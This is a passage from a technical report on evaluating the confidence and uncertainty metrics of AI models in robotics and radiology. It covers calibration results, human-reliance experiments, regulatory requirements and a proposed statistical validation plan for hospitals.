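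Zollo and Zemel tracked confidence throughout the task for six combinations of model and task set. ECE and Brier scores improved sharply until about halfway, then levelled off or got worse. The gap in average confidence between successful and failed attempts was also largest around halfway. A plausible explanation for the later decline is that token probabilities describe the model's certainty about its next movement, which can stay high even after the robot has knocked over a bottle.

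The choice of metric again affected which method looked best. Averaging all the confidences since the start of the task gave a Brier score that improved throughout the task but an ECE that generally got worse. The average was lower for failed attempts than for successful ones, but near the end it remained high even in a group of attempts that almost all failed. Someone could use the average to rank attempts by risk, but not to estimate their probability of success.

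The usefulness of a warning depends on its timing as well as its accuracy. A metric with an AUROC of 0.75 before the robot touches a glass may prevent more damage than one with an AUROC of 0.95 after the glass has fallen. An average over the whole task can hide this difference. Late measurements also leave out attempts that have already ended, so Godwin's AUROC after 260 steps, for instance, covers a different set of attempts than an early measurement would.

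Repeated checks also create more chances for a false alarm. If each check has a 1% chance of wrongly stopping a successful attempt, 100 independent checks would stop 63% of successful attempts. Confidence scores from successive checks are usually similar, so the real share would be lower. The operator still has to set the threshold using the false alarm rate per attempt, not per check.

Zollo and Zemel sketch a rule that stops the robot only when it is close to an object and its confidence is in the lowest tenth for that stage of the task. In one attempt, the rule could have stopped the robot before it knocked over a wine bottle. In another, confidence dropped below the threshold during a grasp, but the robot went on to succeed. The stages are defined using each attempt's final length, which is unknown until the attempt ends, so a deployed robot would need another way to estimate its progress.

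### VLAConf and a physical robot

*VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) estimates confidence from a robot model's internal representations instead of token probabilities, which many newer robot models do not produce. The method compares the model's current representation with those from successful demonstrations at the same step, and lowers confidence when the state is unfamiliar. For example, an open gripper is familiar before a grasp but unusual after the robot should have lifted something. The method then uses labelled attempts to convert the result to a probability.

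In simulation, Huang and colleagues compared it with a constant prediction equal to the average success rate:

| Method | ECE | Brier score | AUROC for failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant success rate | 0.017 | 0.094 | 0.50 |
| Linear model trained on outcomes | 0.056 | 0.072 | 0.73 |
| VLAConf | 0.062 | 0.068 | 0.88 |

ECE ranks these methods in exactly the opposite order to AUROC and puts the constant first, as it did for the ten chest scans.

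Huang and colleagues then ran 151 trials with a physical robot arm. The last column below gives the Brier score, p(1 − p), for always reporting the task's success rate, p.

| Task | Successful trials | VLAConf, Brier score | Constant success rate, Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a cup on a table | 48 of 50 | 0.053 | 0.038 |
| Put a toy duck in a cooker | 43 of 53 | 0.155 | 0.153 |
| Fold a towel | 24 of 48 | 0.271 | 0.250 |

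The constant does better on all three tasks. It has the advantage of hindsight, because nobody knows the exact success rate before the trials. Still, these results do not support Huang and colleagues' conclusion that the confidence remains informative on a physical robot. VLAConf's Brier score is worse on harder tasks, but so is the constant's. An AUROC for each task could show whether the method at least ranks failures correctly, but Huang and colleagues report none for the physical trials. For the cup, it would rest on only two failures.

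The strongest evidence that VLAConf is useful comes from another simulation, in which a low score triggered temporary help from a stronger robot controller. Without help, the robot succeeded in 88.7% of 300 attempts. When low scores triggered help in 10% of attempts, it succeeded in 94.7%, compared with 89.7% when Huang and colleagues provided help in a similar number of attempts chosen at random. This comparison directly measures whether using the score improves the robot's success rate, which ECE and AUROC do not.

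However, more help did not always improve success. With help in 30% of attempts, VLAConf achieved 92.0% success, while asking for help at a fixed time achieved 94.0% with slightly less help. VLAConf also identified the riskiest attempts using data from each complete attempt. A robot in service would have to decide without knowing how the attempt would continue, so the method's benefit could be smaller.

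### How people use displayed confidence

People don't follow a threshold as mechanically as a robot controller can. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, recruited 272 US adults online and asked them to judge from a table of personal details whether someone earned more than $80,000. The study did not specifically recruit clinicians, and the task involved no images. One group worked alone, and four groups saw predictions from an AI system that was right on 32 of the 40 cases.

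| What participants saw | Average share of right decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI | 0.780 |
| AI prediction | 0.790 |
| Prediction and overall accuracy of 80% | 0.796 |
| Prediction and confidence in this case | 0.825 |
| Prediction, overall accuracy, and accuracy on similar cases | 0.815 |

Only the last two groups scored significantly higher than the group without AI, and only they beat the AI's own score of 0.80. Telling people the overall accuracy did not clearly help, perhaps because it doesn't show which predictions to reject. Showing them accuracy on similar cases helped, but no more than showing an ordinary confidence score. The group shown accuracy on similar cases scored 0.025 higher than the group that saw only the prediction, a difference of about 1.5 standard errors, so the extra information may have contributed little.

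Behzad and colleagues chose the AI's eight errors so that four had suitably low confidence and four had misleadingly high confidence. Compared with participants who saw only the AI's prediction, those who also saw its confidence, or its accuracy on similar cases, were less likely to follow it on the low-confidence errors and more likely to follow it on the high-confidence ones. Showing this information can therefore improve the average decision while making people worse at catching the AI's confident errors.

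The participants also learned after every decision whether they had been right. Radiologists may wait months for such feedback or never get it, so they have less opportunity to learn when to trust a confidence score.

Gurney, Behzad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence Scores*, use the same experiment to recommend how medical AI should inform physicians. They emphasise accuracy on similar cases, which they describe as especially valuable when the AI is wrong but confident. The original results fit this poorly, because participants who saw that information followed confident errors more often than those who saw only the prediction. The small difference from the confidence group was not statistically significant. Physicians may respond differently, but this experiment can't show how.

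The format of a confidence score also matters. Cao, Liu and Huang (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, found that showing people calibrated uncertainty was not enough on its own, and that presenting it as a frequency helped. "Wrong in 3 of 10 cases like this" may be easier to act on than "70% confidence". If so, two hospitals could use equally good scores and get different results because they display them differently.

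Explanations can have the same double effect as confidence. Khanna, Wang and colleagues had 257 medical students make 3,855 diagnostic decisions with AI advice. Adding explanations raised the students' accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when it was wrong. If the advice were right 90% of the time, average accuracy would rise by about 3.4 points, so reporting only the average would hide the drop in accuracy when the advice is wrong.

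Trained clinicians may be better at resisting bad advice. Digital Health Insights describes a study in which clinicians were much less easily persuaded by AI explanations that conflicted with their own judgment. The explanations also made the clinicians' confidence match their accuracy more closely, but did not improve diagnosis beyond the AI's prediction alone. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports a related result in chest imaging from Song's team at Seoul National University Hospital. High model confidence was associated with correct decisions, and expertise appeared to protect readers from persuasive but wrong reasoning. A hospital should therefore test a display on the radiologists who will use it and include cases where the model is confidently wrong.

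### Evidence from hospital records and working systems

RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* describes a Dutch strategy for breast cancer screening that uses an AI system's uncertainty to divide the work between the system and radiologists. Applied to more than 40,000 past exams, the strategy would have reduced radiologists' workload by 38% without changing the number of women recalled for further tests or the number of cancers detected.

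This result is better evidence for a working threshold than an AUROC, because it measures outcomes that matter to a screening programme. But the researchers applied the strategy retrospectively. In live use, radiologists would know that the AI had passed them the uncertain exams and would see fewer easy ones among them, and either change could affect how they read. The result also supports only one system and its threshold, and does not show that a benchmark would have picked the best system.

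Prospective studies follow cases as they arrive, but they may measure something other than the reliability of uncertainty scores. *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (2026) examines how quickly radiologists finish their reports. They could finish faster because a model's uncertainty scores are useful or because they trust the model too much, and turnaround times don't show which.

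*Postdeployment Monitoring and Surveillance Methods, Guidelines, and Possibilities for AI in Radiology* describes a spectrum of oversight, from a human "in the loop" to a human "out of the loop". The level of oversight determines what a hospital can learn from its records. If a radiologist reads every scan, the hospital can compare each AI answer with a second reading. Without that reading, it may discover an error in an accepted answer only when the patient returns.

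### Linking a benchmark ranking to errors in service

None of these studies tests whether the models that a metric ranks highest on a benchmark let through the fewest errors in deployment. Such a study could start with a silent trial, in which several models read every incoming scan but staff don't see their answers. Researchers would record each model's benchmark rank, version, settings and threshold before the first scan arrives. They would then log every answer and its uncertainty score, and have radiologists establish the correct diagnosis without seeing the models' answers.

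Checking every scan may cost too much, but checking only the uncertain ones would miss the most important errors, which are in the confident answers. Suppose a model reads 10,000 scans and its threshold accepts 8,000 answers. If radiologists check a random 800 of these and find 16 errors, the estimate is 160 errors among all accepted answers, with a 95% interval of about 90 to 260. If researchers check all the uncertain answers and combine them with this sample to calculate AUROC, they must count each sampled answer ten times because it represents ten accepted answers.

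Other uses make the outcome harder to observe. A blind person who photographs a medicine label may be unable to check the AI's reading of it, so a sighted reviewer would have to examine a sample of photographs, with the users' consent. In a self-driving car, a safety driver who takes over may prevent the error that researchers want to count. The researchers would need to replay the situation in a simulator, or they would count an overcautious driver's unnecessary takeovers as model errors.

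Comparing only a few models would provide little evidence about the metric. Four models can be ranked in 24 ways, so a useless metric would match their ranking in deployment exactly about one time in 24. The researchers would need more models, preferably at several hospitals. As in the test suggested for the Refusal Index, they should have each model answer the same share of scans and compare the metric's predictions with those from accuracy alone.

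A silent trial cannot show how radiologists would react to the scores. To test this, the hospital could randomly assign scans to be read with or without the score on the screen, and compare the errors in the final reports. It should separately count the scans on which the model was confidently wrong, because participants in the income experiment did worse on such cases when they had more information.

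## What to test before using a metric in a safety assessment

Before a hospital starts a silent trial, it has to choose a metric and decide what result would be good enough. Regulators largely leave both choices open. The AI Act's articles on testing and accuracy, the US guidance on tools for evaluating medical devices and the main US framework for AI risk do not require a specific uncertainty metric, but they do set conditions on how developers choose and justify one.

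### Binding rules in the EU

The EU's AI Act is law, but its duties for high-risk systems, which include many diagnostic devices, don't apply yet. According to the National Law Review, they will apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI inside products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed these duties, cites delays in preparing the technical standards that developers need in order to comply.

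The European Commission's *Article 9* requires developers to test a high-risk system before sale against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose. They must also manage risks for as long as the system is in use, taking account of monitoring data collected after sale. Defining the metric in advance stops developers from picking the one that gives the best final result. But they still choose the metric and the threshold, and may already know from earlier experiments which ones favour their system.

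The European Commission's *Article 15* requires a system to be accurate and robust enough for its purpose and to perform consistently throughout its life. A stable ranking of models doesn't show consistent performance, because every model can get worse while the order stays the same. The article also requires developers to state accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use, but it doesn't mention calibration or uncertainty. A hospital could therefore learn that a model is 94% accurate but not whether its confidence is lower on the 6% of cases it gets wrong.

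### Guidance and drafts

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) runs a voluntary programme that assesses measurement tools separately from the devices they evaluate. *Qualification of Medical Device Development Tools* (2023), the FDA's nonbinding guidance, describes the process. The developer proposes a tool, a context of use, a plan for collecting evidence and the results that would count as a pass. The FDA then compares the evidence with those criteria. If the tool falls short, the agency can reject it or recommend a different context of use.

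A context of use states what the tool measures, who uses it and how, the stage of a device's development at which they use it, and the limits on its use, such as a particular group of patients. A tool for many kinds of device may need more evidence than a tool for one kind, so a metric recommended for all multimodal models would need a great deal of evidence.

The evidence can include construct validity and external validity. Under the heading "Reliability and Reproducibility", the FDA also expects developers to show repeatedly how strongly the measurement is related to the outcome of interest. Despite the heading, this requires validity, so a metric that only ranked models in a stable order would not be enough.

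The programme covers tools for evaluating devices. A test that helps diagnose patients would probably count as a device itself. By that reasoning, an uncertainty metric calculated on a test set could go through the programme, but an uncertainty score used to decide which scans a radiologist doesn't need to read would need review as part of the diagnostic system.

The FDA's *Medical Device Development Tools (MDDT)* lists 21 qualified tools, the latest from February 2026. They include patient questionnaires, a database of lethal heart rhythms and several computer models. Judging by their titles, none measures an AI system's uncertainty. Someone could propose such a metric, since the FDA accepts submissions for any tool that assesses a device's safety, effectiveness or performance.

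The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023, is also voluntary. It recommends that organisations show a system to be valid and reliable, document how far the results apply beyond the conditions in which it was developed, and evaluate the metrics themselves.

The most relevant international standard, ISO/IEC TS 25223, *Guidance and requirements for uncertainty quantification in AI systems*, has no published text. It became a registered project in August 2024, and its catalogue entry lists no later stage. The IEC proposal covers terminology, methods, applications and requirements for every stage of a system's life. According to the proposal, existing standards don't cover uncertainty quantification in detail.

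DIN's *Uncertainty quantification in machine learning* (2024), a German specification, may show what to expect from TS 25223, because the plan for TS 25223 follows its structure almost clause by clause. The German specification has requirements or recommendations on calibration, overconfidence and statistical confidence. But its examples of calibration metrics are in an annex marked "informative", so users don't have to apply them.

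Two other documents, both from ISO/IEC, cover related subjects. *Overview of testing AI systems* (2025) helps testers choose methods according to risk, and *Reliability assessment of AI systems* is a working draft on statistical measures of reliability.

| Document | Legal force | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 9 and 15 | Binding | In medical devices, applies from August 2028 |
| FDA guidance on development tools | Nonbinding | Final, 2023 |
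| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary | Published, 2023 |
| DIN SPEC 92005 | Voluntary | Published, 2024 |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, on testing | Voluntary | Published, 2025 |
| ISO/IEC TS 25570, on reliability | None yet | Working draft |
| ISO/IEC TS 25223, on uncertainty | None yet | Registered project |

### A validation sequence

The following sequence of tests is based on the regulators' general conditions and the failures that researchers have found with benchmarks, altered images and shifted data. No regulator has endorsed it, and the pass criteria are suggestions for a hospital that wants a model to report some scans without a radiologist.

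| Step | Failure it detects | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the context of use and the cost of errors | The metric rewards a trade-off the hospital would reject | The same model comes first at every error cost the hospital considers plausible |
| 2. Check correctness labels against experts | The labels favour a style or length of answer | Expert labels lead to the same choice of model and score |
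| 3. Compare the metric with accuracy | The metric only repeats accuracy | At equal answered shares, it predicts accepted errors better than accuracy does |
| 4. Remove or damage the image | The score doesn't depend on the image | The system declines all of 59 unreadable scans and still accepts clear ones |
| 5. Test subgroups and shifted data with a fixed threshold | A good average hides a group with many errors | Every group meets the error limit separately |
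| 6. Run the model silently on local scans | Public test data differ from the hospital's | The upper 95% bound on the rate of accepted errors is within the limit |
| 7. Set rules for monitoring and revalidation | The system gets worse after approval | Written limits stop automatic reporting, and listed changes restart the tests |

The early steps mostly use stored scans, so a hospital can reject a poor metric before it spends much of its radiologists' time.

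The context of use has to specify whether the error limit applies to each read or to the average across accepted reads. Suppose the hospital accepts 100 reads, of which 90 have a 0.5% chance of being wrong and ten have a 15.5% chance. The average is 2%, but few radiologists would want to release the last ten unchecked. If the hospital wants each read to meet the limit, it needs calibrated confidences and a threshold of 98%. The average error across accepted reads can't show that each one meets the limit.

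The radiologists who supply the labels will also make mistakes, which matter when the limit is this low. If a radiologist wrongly disagrees with 1% of correct reads, even a perfect model has only a 22% chance of getting through 149 reads without an apparent error. A second radiologist should therefore review each disagreement. They should also check a random sample of the agreements, because reviewing only disagreements misses cases where the model and the first radiologist made the same mistake, and so underestimates the model's error rate.

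To test whether a metric responds to how well a model's uncertainty scores flag its errors, an evaluator can take a model whose scores are known to be informative and shuffle them at random among the questions, leaving the answers unchanged. Accuracy stays the same, but the scores no longer indicate which answers are likely to be wrong. AUROC will fall to about 0.5, while average entropy will not change, so a hospital shouldn't use average entropy to judge how well a model flags its errors.

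A metric that passes the shuffling test may still not be useful for choosing between models. Only a silent trial of several models, like the one described earlier, can show whether it is. A hospital that has already chosen its model can instead test whether the metric keeps the error rate among accepted scans within a set limit. If the model is wrong on 100 of 1,000 scans, 400 scans accepted at random would include about 40 errors. To meet a limit of 2%, the 400 scans accepted using the metric's scores must include no more than eight.

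The fourth step uses 59 unreadable scans because, by the usual bound for zero failures, if the system accepts none of them, the hospital can be 95% confident that it would accept fewer than 5% of such scans. A model may still read scans with milder damage correctly, so for those the hospital should check that errors among accepted reads stay within the limit. It should also count how many clear scans the system accepts, because a system that declines everything would pass both tests.

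When testing subgroups, the hospital should choose the threshold on one set of scans and then keep it fixed. If a group has too few scans for a useful bound, the hospital hasn't shown that the system is safe for that group, and it can exclude the group from the context of use. For instance, children's scans could continue to go to a radiologist until there are enough of them to test.

### A limit of 2% for four imaging types

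Suppose the hospital wants at most 2% errors among automatically accepted reads of chest X-rays, bone X-rays, head CT scans and mammograms, with 95% confidence for each type. It needs 149 accepted reads per type with no errors, based on the error bound for small samples. If the model accepts 40% of scans, the hospital needs to test about 373 scans per type, or 1,490 in all.

The acceptance rate may differ between scan types. If the model accepts only 15% of mammograms, the hospital needs to collect 994 of them. It should keep collecting scans until each type has enough accepted reads, instead of stopping at 1,490 scans.

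One wrong read among the 149 chest X-rays would raise the upper bound for that type to 3.1%, and the model would fail. A plan that allows one error needs 236 accepted reads. Adding 87 reads after the first error, and passing the model if they contain no more errors, gives it a second chance to pass. If its true error rate is 2%, its overall chance of passing is then 7.5% instead of 5%.

The hospital can allow a second chance if it sets the rule before the trial. For example, it could pass a type after 183 error-free reads or, if there is exactly one error, continue to 248 reads in total and accept no more errors. A model with a 2% error rate would then pass just under 5% of the time. If staff change the system to fix the cause of an error, it is a new system and needs a new sample.

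The smallest plan also fails many good models. The table shows results for a model whose true error rate in every type is 0.5%, a quarter of the limit.

| Errors allowed per type | Accepted reads needed per type | Scans needed in total | Chance of passing one type | Chance of passing all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 149 | 1,490 | 47% | 5% |
| 1 | 236 | 2,360 | 67% | 20% |
| 2 | 313 | 3,130 | 79% | 39% |
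| 5 | 523 | 5,230 | 95% | 82% |

All four plans give the same protection against a model with a 2% error rate. The larger plans mainly make the hospital less likely to reject a model that is good enough. With 1,490 scans, the hospital should expect at least one type to fail unless the model makes almost no errors on the reads it accepts.

The hospital must also decide whether to approve the model for each type separately. If it will use the model only when all four types pass, 95% confidence for each is enough. If it will use the model for whichever types pass, and all four are just over the limit, it has up to an 18.5% chance of approving at least one. Raising the requirement to 217 error-free reads per type brings that chance below 5%.

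After approval, the hospital could have radiologists check a random 100 accepted reads of each type every month, and stop automatic reporting for a type if they find three or more errors. With a true error rate of 0.5%, this would cause a false alarm in 1.4% of months for each type. If the rate rose to 5%, the check would have an 88% chance of catching it in the first month. If it rose to 3%, which is also over the limit, the chance would be only 58%, so the hospital should also add up the results over several months.

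A change in the share of accepted scans is a useful early warning because detecting it requires no labels. If the model suddenly accepts 55% of chest X-rays instead of 40%, someone should find out why. The relevant tests should be repeated whenever the model version, prompt, temperature, quantization level or scanner changes, even if the monthly figures look normal.

### Cost, scarce labels and new models

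Radiologists have to establish the correct diagnosis for only 596 of the 1,490 scans, because the error bound uses only accepted reads. If two radiologists each spend five minutes per scan, this takes about 100 hours in total. A hospital that takes 200 such scans a day would save nearly seven hours a day by accepting 40% of the reads automatically, so it would recover the 100 hours in about 15 days. The monthly checks would take another 33 hours if one radiologist did them.

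A hospital with 20 scans a day would need 75 days to collect the scans, and the monthly checks would cover more reads than the model accepts, so automatic reporting may not be worth it. Small hospitals could share the costs of testing a metric and a model, and the FDA encourages this kind of cooperation for measurement tools. Each hospital would still have to check that its own scanners and patients resemble those in the shared data.

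The four bounds apply to imaging types, so a model could meet all of them while missing every case of a disease that appears in one scan in 500. Archived scans with confirmed diagnoses can supply more examples and show that a model misses the disease. However, a sample deliberately enriched with cases of the disease can't be mixed with the silent run to estimate the overall error rate.

Developers may also replace a model before the hospital has finished testing it, so it helps to store the scans and the experts' diagnoses. The hospital can then test a new version on the same scans without new labels. But as it tests more models on those scans, it becomes more likely that one will do well by chance. If 20 models each had a true error rate of 2% and made independent errors, there would be a 64% chance that at least one of them read 149 stored scans without an error. The hospital can use stored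 scans to choose among models, but it should test the chosen model on fresh ones.

If the developer updates a model every few weeks without keeping the old version available, the hospital may never complete a valid test, because results from the old version don't automatically apply to the new one. The hospital should then negotiate for a fixed version or keep radiologists reading every scan.

### When the metric becomes a target

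Once buyers choose models by a metric, developers have a reason to improve the number however they can. AUROC, for example, can rise when a model gets worse. In the earlier example of ten chest scans, the model read scan 8 correctly with 55% confidence. If it had read that scan wrongly with the same confidence, accuracy would have dropped from 60% to 50%, but AUROC would have risen from 0.75 to 0.84. AUROC would have risen because the new error would be easy to flag from its low confidence, and there would be one fewer low-confidence correct answer to mistake for an error.

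Few developers would make a model worse on purpose to raise its AUROC, but they could do so by accident if they compare hundreds of training runs and keep the one with the highest score. The error rate among accepted answers is easier to game, because declining more cases usually lowers it.

Developers can also publish results selectively. Kearns cites evidence that selective reporting of commercial models' results distorted comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard. Public test scans may also end up in a model's training data, which could make the model accurate and confident on them for reasons that don't apply to new patients.

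The hospital can make gaming harder by keeping its test scans private and setting a minimum share of scans the model must answer, alongside the error limit. It should also look at accuracy and AUROC together. The best protection is to count wrong reads among the local scans the model accepts. If a developer lowers that count on scans it has never seen, with the model answering the same share, the model is probably safer. The model could still make fewer errors overall but more of the dangerous ones, so radiologists should also grade how serious each error is.

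### Provisional use with human review

A hospital may have a metric that passes the early tests but too few local scans to complete the remaining ones. Refusing to use the metric would also carry risk, because radiologists miss findings too. The case for provisional use is strongest when the metric only helps choose a model whose scores direct extra attention, and a radiologist still reads every scan. The FDA guidance similarly lists complementary information and later confirmatory data as ways to reduce the risk of relying on a measurement tool.

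The hospital could, for example, send the 20% of scans with the highest uncertainty scores to a second radiologist. If half of the first radiologist's errors are in that group, the second radiologist will see 2.5 times as many of them as in a random 20%. The scores don't have to be calibrated or rank the scans perfectly. But the hospital has to check that the scores pick out scans that radiologists misread, which may differ from the scans that the model misreads.

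Human review gives less protection if the first radiologist reads scans less carefully when the model's confidence is high. The hospital can check for this with the randomised comparison described earlier, hiding the model's answer and score on a tenth of scans until the radiologist has written a report. These reports can also serve as the first expert labels for the silent run, so the hospital can collect the missing evidence while it uses the scores.
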